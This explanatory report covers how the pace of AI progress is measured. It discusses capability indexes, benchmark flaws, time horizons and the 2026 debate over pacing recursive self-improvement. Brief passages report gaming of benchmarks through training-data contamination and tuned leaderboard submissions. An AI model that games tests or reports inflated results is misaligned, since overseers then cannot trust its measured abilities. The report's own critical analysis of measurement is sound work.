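# Measuring the Speed of AI Development: Indicators of Capability, Deployment and Governance Change, and Their Limits

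## What it means to measure the pace of AI

The pace of AI development is the speed at which AI systems, their use and the rules around them change. Researchers, companies and governments try to measure it with indicators, which are series of numbers collected in the same way at successive dates. Examples include the best test score any AI model has reached so far, the share of firms that use AI, the number of AI laws a legislature passes in a year, and the number of AI accidents in a public register.

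Public opinion is a poor guide to how fast AI is developing. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast essay from July 2026, Wiblin recalls that opinion about AI was gloomy in October 2025. The public considered OpenAI's model GPT-5 a flop, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) as "slop". Two months later, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Yet GPT-5 had been in line with the existing capability trend. Wiblin's preferred measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many tests. It kept rising along the trend it had followed since late 2024.

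This report uses the following terms throughout. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given date, and a frontier series plots the best score achieved up to each date. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. A release makes a model available, and any count of releases needs a stated rule for whether to include cases such as a preview for a dozen companies or a small update to an old model. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, as defined by the register that records it. Exposure is the amount of AI use during which an incident could happen. Dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate, just as road-safety statisticians divide crashes by kilometres driven. If crashes and traffic both double, the danger per kilometre stays the same.

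### Level, rate and acceleration

Suppose an index of capability takes these values at the end of six successive years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (points) | 100 | 104 | 110 | 122 | 134 | 144 |
| Gain over the previous year | – | 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Change in the gain | – | – | +2 | +6 | 0 | −2 |

The level is the value at a given date. The rate of progress is how much the level changes per unit of time, which in this example is the yearly gain. Acceleration is a rise in that rate. The level rises every year. The rate doubles in year 4, which is acceleration, and stays at that peak in year 5, so there is no acceleration that year. In year 6 the level is at its highest, but the rate falls to 10 points, which is still two and a half times the gain in year 2. The claim that AI is advancing fast can therefore be true while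 the claim that it is speeding up is false.

Acceleration is also much harder to detect than level. Suppose each yearly value has an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A gain is the difference between two values, so its error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 2$, or 2.8 points. The change in the gain depends on three values and counts the middle one twice, so the standard deviation of its error is $\sqrt{6} \times 2$, or 4.9 points. The drop of 2 in year 6 could then easily be noise, and even the jump of 6 in year 4 would be only slightly more than one standard deviation.

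Measuring change in points suits an index that moves in roughly equal steps. Many AI series, including computing power and revenue, grow by multiplying instead. A quantity that runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 gains more each year in absolute terms, but its growth rate is constant because it doubles every year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, it forms a straight line. Analysts usually treat that straight line as steady progress and reserve "acceleration" for a line that gets steeper. The choice of scale can change whether progress appears steady or slowing. In the table, the gain in year 5 equals the gain in year 4 in points, but as a percentage of the previous level it falls from 10.9 to 9.8.

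The doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double, summarizes the steepness of such a line. A doubling time of $d$ days means growth by a factor of $2^{365/d}$ in a year. Wiblin puts the doubling time of the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time) at seven months until mid-2024 and four months since. Seven months (about 213 days) gives a factor of 3.3 a year, and four months (about 122 days) gives a factor of 8. Over two years the factors are 11 and 64. A small error in $d$ can therefore produce a large error in the growth factor. If the doubling time were four and a half months instead of four, the two-year factor would be 40 instead of 64.

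A yearly growth factor $f$ can also be converted back to a doubling time in days, $d = 365 \times \ln 2 / \ln f$, which can make large growth rates easier to compare. Wiblin reports that the revenue of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, grew at an annualised 8,400% (85-fold a year) over five and a half months, and at a pace of 116-fold a year over the last three of them. The corresponding doubling times are 57 and 53 days, which are much closer together than the yearly factors. Both figures scale a few months of growth up to a full year, and neither is a forecast. Wiblin notes that if the trend simply continued, Anthropic's revenue would match the whole world's current GDP in early 2028.

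Confusing stocks with flows is a common error. A stock is a quantity at a moment, such as the number of AI laws in force, while a flow is a quantity per period, such as the number of laws passed per year. A running total of incidents keeps climbing even if each year brings fewer incidents than the last, so only its slope shows the pace. A frontier series, which plots the best score so far, has a milder form of the same problem. It can never fall, and it rises in jumps separated by flat stretches.

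Short measurement windows also distort flows. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count four major models from four laboratories in the 25 days from 17 November to 11 December 2025. Scaling that count up to a year gives 58 major models, which is not a credible estimate of the annual total.

### Four meanings of pace

People who disagree about the pace of AI are often talking about different quantities. Some mean how fast the best models are improving. Others mean how fast people and firms are adopting them, how fast laws and regulations are changing, or how much time and effort laboratories need to make the next improvement.

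A review by Sarma and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND (language models drafted most of the text, and researchers directed and checked it) distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the gaps seen with earlier technologies are at best a loose guide to those for AI.

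In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei illustrates the slow pace of rulemaking by likening political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. The pace of laboratories matters separately because AI now does part of the work of building AI, and because laboratories hold models that outsiders have not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

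An episode from 2026 shows that the four can change separately. Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls, then restored access, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. During those weeks, use of Anthropic's two models fell to zero, though their capability had not changed. Government restrictions had tightened, but this might well not have shown up in a count of new statutes. Outsiders could not tell from the suspension how fast research was going inside either company. An observer who tracked only access would have recorded a slowdown that would not have appeared in the best score so far.

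### Three demands on an indicator

An indicator should measure what it is meant to measure. Psychologists call this construct validity, and AI benchmarks often fall short on it. MMLU, a test across 57 academic subjects, is supposed to measure knowledge and understanding. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions and GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time. The model's training data may therefore have included the questions, in which case its score partly measures memory. The pressure on laboratories to do well makes this worse, because a test that everyone optimises for stops being a good measure of the underlying ability.

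The indicator should also be comparable over time. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, against roughly 90% for human experts. Many later frontier models scored in the high 80s because the test had little room left to register improvement. A rate of progress computed from MMLU alone would therefore make it look as if AI had nearly stopped improving after 2023. Comparability can also fail less visibly, when the model tested is not the model released. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, but the version it released to the public differed substantially, so the score was not a reliable measure of the released model.

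Finally, an indicator should help someone make a stated decision. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, and adoption figures would come too late. They would let labour policy respond to observed changes in jobs and wages, but they add that retraining programmes and unemployment insurance take years to build, so a government that waits for job losses before starting will not have them ready in time.

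These demands conflict. Spending on computing power is fairly easy to compare across years, and Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing as a robust signal, but computing power is necessary, not sufficient, for capability. Benchmarks measure capability more directly but stop being useful within a couple of years. The review recommends reading several imperfect series side by side, which is sensible as long as the reader remembers which of the four paces each one tracks.

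### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until 2026, the pace of AI mostly concerned forecasters. In late July of that year, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public letter, and the count later passed 1,350. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not ask for a pause.

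Fortune called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, and the letter does not define pace. OpenAI responded that acceleration might at some point be "so high" that the world would need to pace the rate of advancement, but the reply quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* includes no figure for how high that is.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. He claims that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI helps to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He asks for a lower rate of improvement in capabilities, so that work on safety has time to keep up, but writes that pacing does not mean an end to training or technical progress. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown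 in AI development*, adds that Amodei floated a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as a subject for global talks.

Checking the claim requires comparable rates from before and after the summer. Checking compliance with the request likewise requires a baseline and a later measurement. For verification, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's. That would solve the problem of access, but the evaluators would still need a defined quantity to measure.

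An early attempt to measure the pace of AI shows how imprecise the estimates can be. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic had then slowed by a quarter, from 2 times the earlier pace to 1.5 times, the new rate would still fall within the range METR gave before the slowdown. Outsiders cannot narrow the range themselves because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from the public version, a complaint that an OpenAI employee relays in *Iron Makes Iron*.

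Some critics think that pace is the wrong thing to control. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 does not help and that the driver has to stop. The disagreement depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from capability growing faster than the means to control it, slowing down reduces the danger. If the danger lies at some unknown level of capability, and the extra time produces no better safeguards, then any rate above zero eventually reaches that level. Amodei's case assumes that the extra time would be useful. An indicator of capability alone cannot test this assumption, because it does not measure progress in safety.

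In their review, Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" with automatic consequences. They observe that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute their significance once they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They do recommend triggers that would oblige planners to revisit their assumptions, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research, but would not fix the response in advance.

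The historical part of this argument is weaker than the practical part, because governments had mostly not committed themselves to act on the milestones in question. Their inaction is therefore little evidence about what a binding threshold would do. Anthropic has since adopted a small one, which Amodei announced at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as Häggström quotes him, the company will not use that model for research on improving future ones. Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for legislation. A waiting period of any length applies only if someone decides that a new model is more capable than every earlier one, which is hard to judge because models that lead on some benchmarks often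 trail on others.

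## Capability indexes: combining benchmark scores into one series

A benchmark measures progress only while the best models pass some of its tasks and fail others. Once they pass nearly all of them, the benchmark is saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate a good model from a better one. MMLU took about three years to saturate. Newer tests saturate faster, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), some that their designers expected to stay hard for years now do so within months.

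### Why one benchmark is not enough

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released that October, scored 20%, and GPT-5.2, released in December, scored 32%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In September, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that its next flagship scored 98%, and Epoch's site now lists a best score of 100%.

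The launch score comes from the original test and the later scores from a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which Epoch published in June 2026 after an audit found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The new version has 43 problems, down from 50. Epoch also retested a selection of older models. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models largely unchanged. Part of the increase since launch may therefore come from the corrections to the test.

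ARC-AGI-3 scores depend partly on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and manages what it remembers. The benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, gave the best model 0.5% in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark in March, and 30% in July in *Claude Opus 5*. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness with memory features that OpenAI designed. For Claude Fable 5.2, from November, Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports 79% with the standard harness and 97.7% with the other. Comparing the March score with Astra's 99.9% therefore partly measures an improvement in harnesses.

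SWE-bench Verified has a different defect. It asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software and checks the results with automatic tests, some of which reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. OpenAI found this fault in at least 59.4% of them, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that fixed every bug properly could still lose 16 points. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training, so a higher score near the top of the range could reflect better recall, as on MMLU.

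Published summaries of such scores need checking too. The AI Index shows performance on SWE-bench Verified rising from about 60% of a human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, while the same report lists GPT-5.1, from November 2025, as solving about 76% of the tasks. It also cites a Stanford review as finding that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that reviewers confirmed as faulty. If it means that here, the error rate of a whole test is probably much lower.

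Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and three universities examined more than 440 benchmarks and found weaknesses in almost all of them, as Computing reported in *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests*. Even a sound test can give different scores when it is configured differently. One model scored anywhere from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in an Epoch comparison described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

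One remedy is to combine several benchmarks and replace each one as it saturates. The company Artificial Analysis publishes an index of this kind, and in September 2026 it revised the set of tests twice within about a week. It dropped GPQA Diamond, which had saturated, and added harder tests of software and office work. TRT Haber reported in *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* that Astra's score went from 61 to 55 to 53, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 66 to 57 to 53. Neither model had changed, but a chart that joined the three versions of the index would show both getting worse. The publisher can avoid this by rescoring old models on the new tests, but only if the old models are still available, and many would score close to zero. A long series therefore needs to adjust for the difficulty of the tests.

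### How Epoch joins benchmarks together

Epoch's method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimates the difficulty of each benchmark along with the capability of each model. It borrows from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

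where $C$ is the capability of the model, $D$ is the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$. A one-unit improvement in capability raises a model's score from 38% to 62% if the model starts half a unit below the benchmark's difficulty, but only from 95% to 98% if it starts 3 units above. Small errors in the score therefore change the capability estimate far more near the ceiling. A rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of capability, while a rise from 97% to 98% corresponds to 0.42, about ten times as much. On a test of 43 problems, the gap between 98% and a perfect score is a single problem.

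Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a third model has scores on both of their benchmarks. Here is an invented example with three models and two benchmarks, each with a slope of 1.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 38% | – |
| Middle model | 82% | 18% |
| New model | – | 62% |

A score $p$ implies that $C - D = \ln(p/(1-p))$. If the difficulty of the easy benchmark is set at 0, the old model has a capability of −0.5 and the middle model 1.5. The middle model's score of 18% on the hard benchmark means that its capability is 1.5 units below that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. The new model's capability is half a unit above that difficulty, at 3.5. It is 4 units more capable than the old model, although they have no test in common. The formula can also be used to estimate the missing scores. The new model would score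 about 97% on the easy benchmark, and the old model about 3% on the hard one.

In real data, many models link the benchmarks, and the links do not agree exactly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. From these they estimated 255 numbers: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. They chose the numbers that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values to prevent extreme estimates where data are thin. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they do little to connect the tests. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

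The links between benchmarks are weakest among the hardest ones, because few models do well on the newest benchmarks. Most scores there lie on the flat lower end of the curve, where a wide range of difficulty estimates would fit about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

Slopes matter because some benchmarks cover a wide range of ability and others a narrow one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. Scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A narrow benchmark distinguishes similar models very well for a short time and then saturates.

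### Fixing the scale and stating the uncertainty

The formula uses only the product of the slope and the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 7 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, therefore changes no predictions, so researchers have to choose a zero and a unit for the scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

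Epoch anchors the published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 0.84 units between them become 20 points, so one old unit equals about 24 points. GPT-4 converts to 125, close to Epoch's newer estimate of 126.2. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios of ECI scores are meaningless, so a score of 160 does not indicate twice the capability of a score of 80.

Epoch now estimates all the parameters with Bayesian statistics. It starts with a wide range of possible values for each parameter and uses the scores to narrow that range, with a separate level of random noise for each benchmark. This produces a probability distribution for each model, and Epoch publishes the mean as the ECI, along with a 90% credible interval (the 5th to the 95th percentile). Because a score of exactly 100% would imply unlimited capability, Epoch treats it as 99.9%. A model enters the index only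 if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

The anchor models have no interval, because Epoch fixed their values by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors and tends to be wider the further the model is from them. GPT-5.1, which is close to an anchor, has an interval from 148.6 to 150.8, while Claude Fable 5 has one from 159.3 to 165.8. All these intervals assume that the formula is correct, and they don't reflect any uncertainty about whether the benchmarks test the right abilities.

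### The series from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI published these values in a September 2026 table. Each model selected here had the highest ECI at its release among either models that reason step by step before answering or models that do not.

| Released | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
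| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | anchor |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | anchor |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

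Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra gave the model a score of 167 in September. In November Mowshowitz gave 169.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest so far. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. At 14 points a year, an error of 3 points equals less than three months of progress, which is tolerable in a series covering several years but far too large for ranking the leading models. For example, Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and both scores have intervals about 6 points wide.

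Values from different editions of the index are not directly comparable, because every new benchmark result changes the whole fit. The September table gives GPT-5.2 a score of 153.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 150.0. Epoch's later page on GPT-5.2 gives them 155 and 152, while Gemini 3 Pro is still at 153. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost level in September and are now 2 points apart, although neither model changed. Some of the 11-point difference between Fable 5 in the September table and Fable 5.2 in November may therefore come from revisions to the index. It is safer to take all the values from one edition.

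The index also compresses many abilities into one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly correct. They checked how well this works by predicting each score from the fitted parameters. The predictions explain 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do the reverse. If Epoch added several coding benchmarks, Claude models would probably rise in the index without having improved. Mowshowitz's figures show the same unevenness in Fable 5.2, which has the highest ECI on record but scores 85.6% on the programming test ProgramBench, compared with 91.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer.

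Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only favorable ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which also publish unfavorable results. This does not help when a developer has trained a model to do well on particular benchmarks, because the model's ECI then overstates its general ability.

### The objection that capability has no natural vertical axis

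Better data would reduce all of these problems, but a more basic objection would remain even if every score were accurate.

1. To claim that AI improved faster in one year than in another is to compare two differences in capability. The comparison requires a scale on which equal differences represent equal amounts of capability. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30.
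2. Benchmark scores do not provide one. They are evidence about which of two models is better, but the step from 40% to 50% on a test may take much more or much less ability than the step from 50% to 60%.
3. The ECI converts scores into differences with the S-shaped curve, and the choice of that curve is an assumption.
4. Replace every capability $C$ with $g(C)$, where $g$ is any function that always increases, and redraw each benchmark's curve to match. The order of the models and the predicted score of every model on every benchmark stay exactly the same.
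5. A replacement of this kind can turn a straight line into one that bends upwards or downwards.

If this is right, the scores alone cannot settle whether capability is accelerating. For example, a frontier that gains exactly 14 ECI points a year can appear to speed up or slow down on other scales that keep the models in the same order.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
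| ECI | 130 | 144 | 158 | 172 |
| A scale that doubles every 5 ECI points | 1 | 7 | 49 | 338 |
| Square root of (ECI − 100) | 5.5 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 8.5 |

Progress is steady in the first row, explosive in the second and slowing in the third.

Defenders of the index can dispute the fourth step, because redrawing the curves to match makes them lopsided and gives them different shapes on different benchmarks. On the ECI scale, by contrast, a single S-shape, shifted and stretched, fits all the tests. If the real scores follow that shape closely, the data support this scale over others.

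This defence works against extreme changes of scale but is weak against gentle ones. On the doubling scale, a point at the top of ARC-AGI's useful range would be worth six times as much as a point at the bottom, and the distortion in the scores would be obvious. But suppose an ECI point at 170 represents twice as much capability as a point at 130. The value of a point would then change by only about 25% across the 13 useful points of ARC-AGI, which noise could easily hide. Each benchmark's separately fitted slope would absorb most of the rest, and only wide benchmarks such as WeirdML would show much distortion. Yet this gentle rescaling would turn a steady 14 points a year into progress that doubles its speed in less than three years. The scores are therefore least able to rule out the rescalings that would create or erase a moderate acceleration.

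The shared S-shape is also a convention Epoch adopted from educational testing, and AI benchmarks may not fit it. Some have a ceiling below 100% because of faulty tasks, and multiple-choice tests with four options have a floor of 25% because of guessing.

Epoch describes the ECI as linear and says that "in theory" a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the ECI formula, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, whatever its starting score. Epoch concedes that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points, so equal gains on the index may not correspond to equal gains in anything that matters outside benchmarks.

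### Outside quantities, ranks and months of lag

One reply is to relate the index to a measure with natural units, as Ho and colleagues do with METR's time horizon. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models with published horizons. When tested on the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath alone explained 97%, but on only about ten models. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months.

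Hours of work have a true zero and mean the same thing at any date, so this gives the axis a unit. It also changes the shape of the curve, because a straight line in the ECI becomes exponential growth in hours. Plotting the logarithm of hours makes the line straight again. That scale is appropriate if the step from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as large as the step from 100 hours to 200, but the anchor gives no way to test whether it is.

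Capability can also be anchored to other quantities, such as training compute (the computing power used to build a model). Epoch AI estimates that reaching a given level of capability takes about one-sixth as much training compute each year as it did the year before, so an engineer could express a gain in capability as the compute it saves. Anchoring works well for anyone who already knows which quantity matters to them. A firm that wants to know when a model can handle a day's work should look at hours and doesn't need a general scale. But anchoring does not support the claim that general capability, apart from any particular use, is speeding up.

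Another reply is to drop the distances between models and keep only their order. An increasing change of scale cannot alter a ranking, so the objection does not apply. But ranks contain almost no information about pace. GPT-5.2 ranked second of 151 models at its release in December 2025, and on Epoch's later page it ranks 44th of 242. It fell 42 places because companies released many better models. If they had made the same progress in half as many releases, it would have fallen about half as far. A company could therefore make progress look faster by splitting one upgrade into ten. Ranks also hide the size of each lead: Fable 5's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5.2's lead of 3.6 points over Gemini 4 Carbon both count as one place.

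The most useful response is to measure gaps in time. A model's lag is the number of months between the date the frontier first reached its level and the model's own release. This depends only on the order of the models and their release dates, so it is the same on all three scales in the table above. These lags are calculated from the ECI values and release dates in Epoch's September table.

| Model | Released | ECI | First model at that level | Lag |
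|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |

The Chinese company DeepSeek was about a month behind the frontier with R1 and more than eight months behind with V4-Pro. These lags are counted in calendar time, so they do not depend on what an ECI point is worth. Ho and colleagues note that the ten best models of late 2025 were within 0.2 of their units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year. Unlike the calendar count, this conversion assumes a steady trend.

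The lags are uncertain, though, because they are calculated from uncertain scores. The 90% interval for Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Its lag is seven months if its true score is at the bottom of that range, which the frontier reached in December 2025, and less than three months if it is at the top. The frontier moves in jumps, so a small revision of a score can change the lag by months. Epoch also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If this is true of DeepSeek and Moonshot, their real lags are longer than those in the table.

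A lag also cannot show whether the frontier is accelerating. A company that always matches the leading model of six months earlier has a six-month lag whether the leaders gain 5 points a year or 50.

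## Time horizons: measuring capability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of task it completes 50% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. This unit doesn't depend on AI benchmarks, so the scale can cover very different models. GPT-2, from 2019, could barely produce a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, could write complex programs, and no single benchmark had questions easy enough for one and hard enough for the other. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR could still put both on one chart because any task has a human completion time.

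### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method. Its 170 tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulator to run much faster takes 8 hours.

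They then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. The more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. For 21 tasks without usable times, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

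Next, the researchers ran each AI model about eight times on every task and automatically scored each run as a success or a failure. The models succeeded less often on tasks that took humans longer, and the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates.

Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t))$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch uses the same S-shaped function $\sigma$ for the ECI, but METR bases difficulty on human time instead of AI scores, so only $h$ and $\beta$ have to be estimated for each model. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time.

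### The 50% and 80% horizons

Take a model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. The formula predicts these success rates:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so $\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$ must equal $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, a factor of 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days compared with 207.

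The same formula gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

The 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement either, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a change in the data at one end moves the curve at the other. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model counted as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Without the occasional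 failures on easy tasks, the curve could be steeper, so it crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

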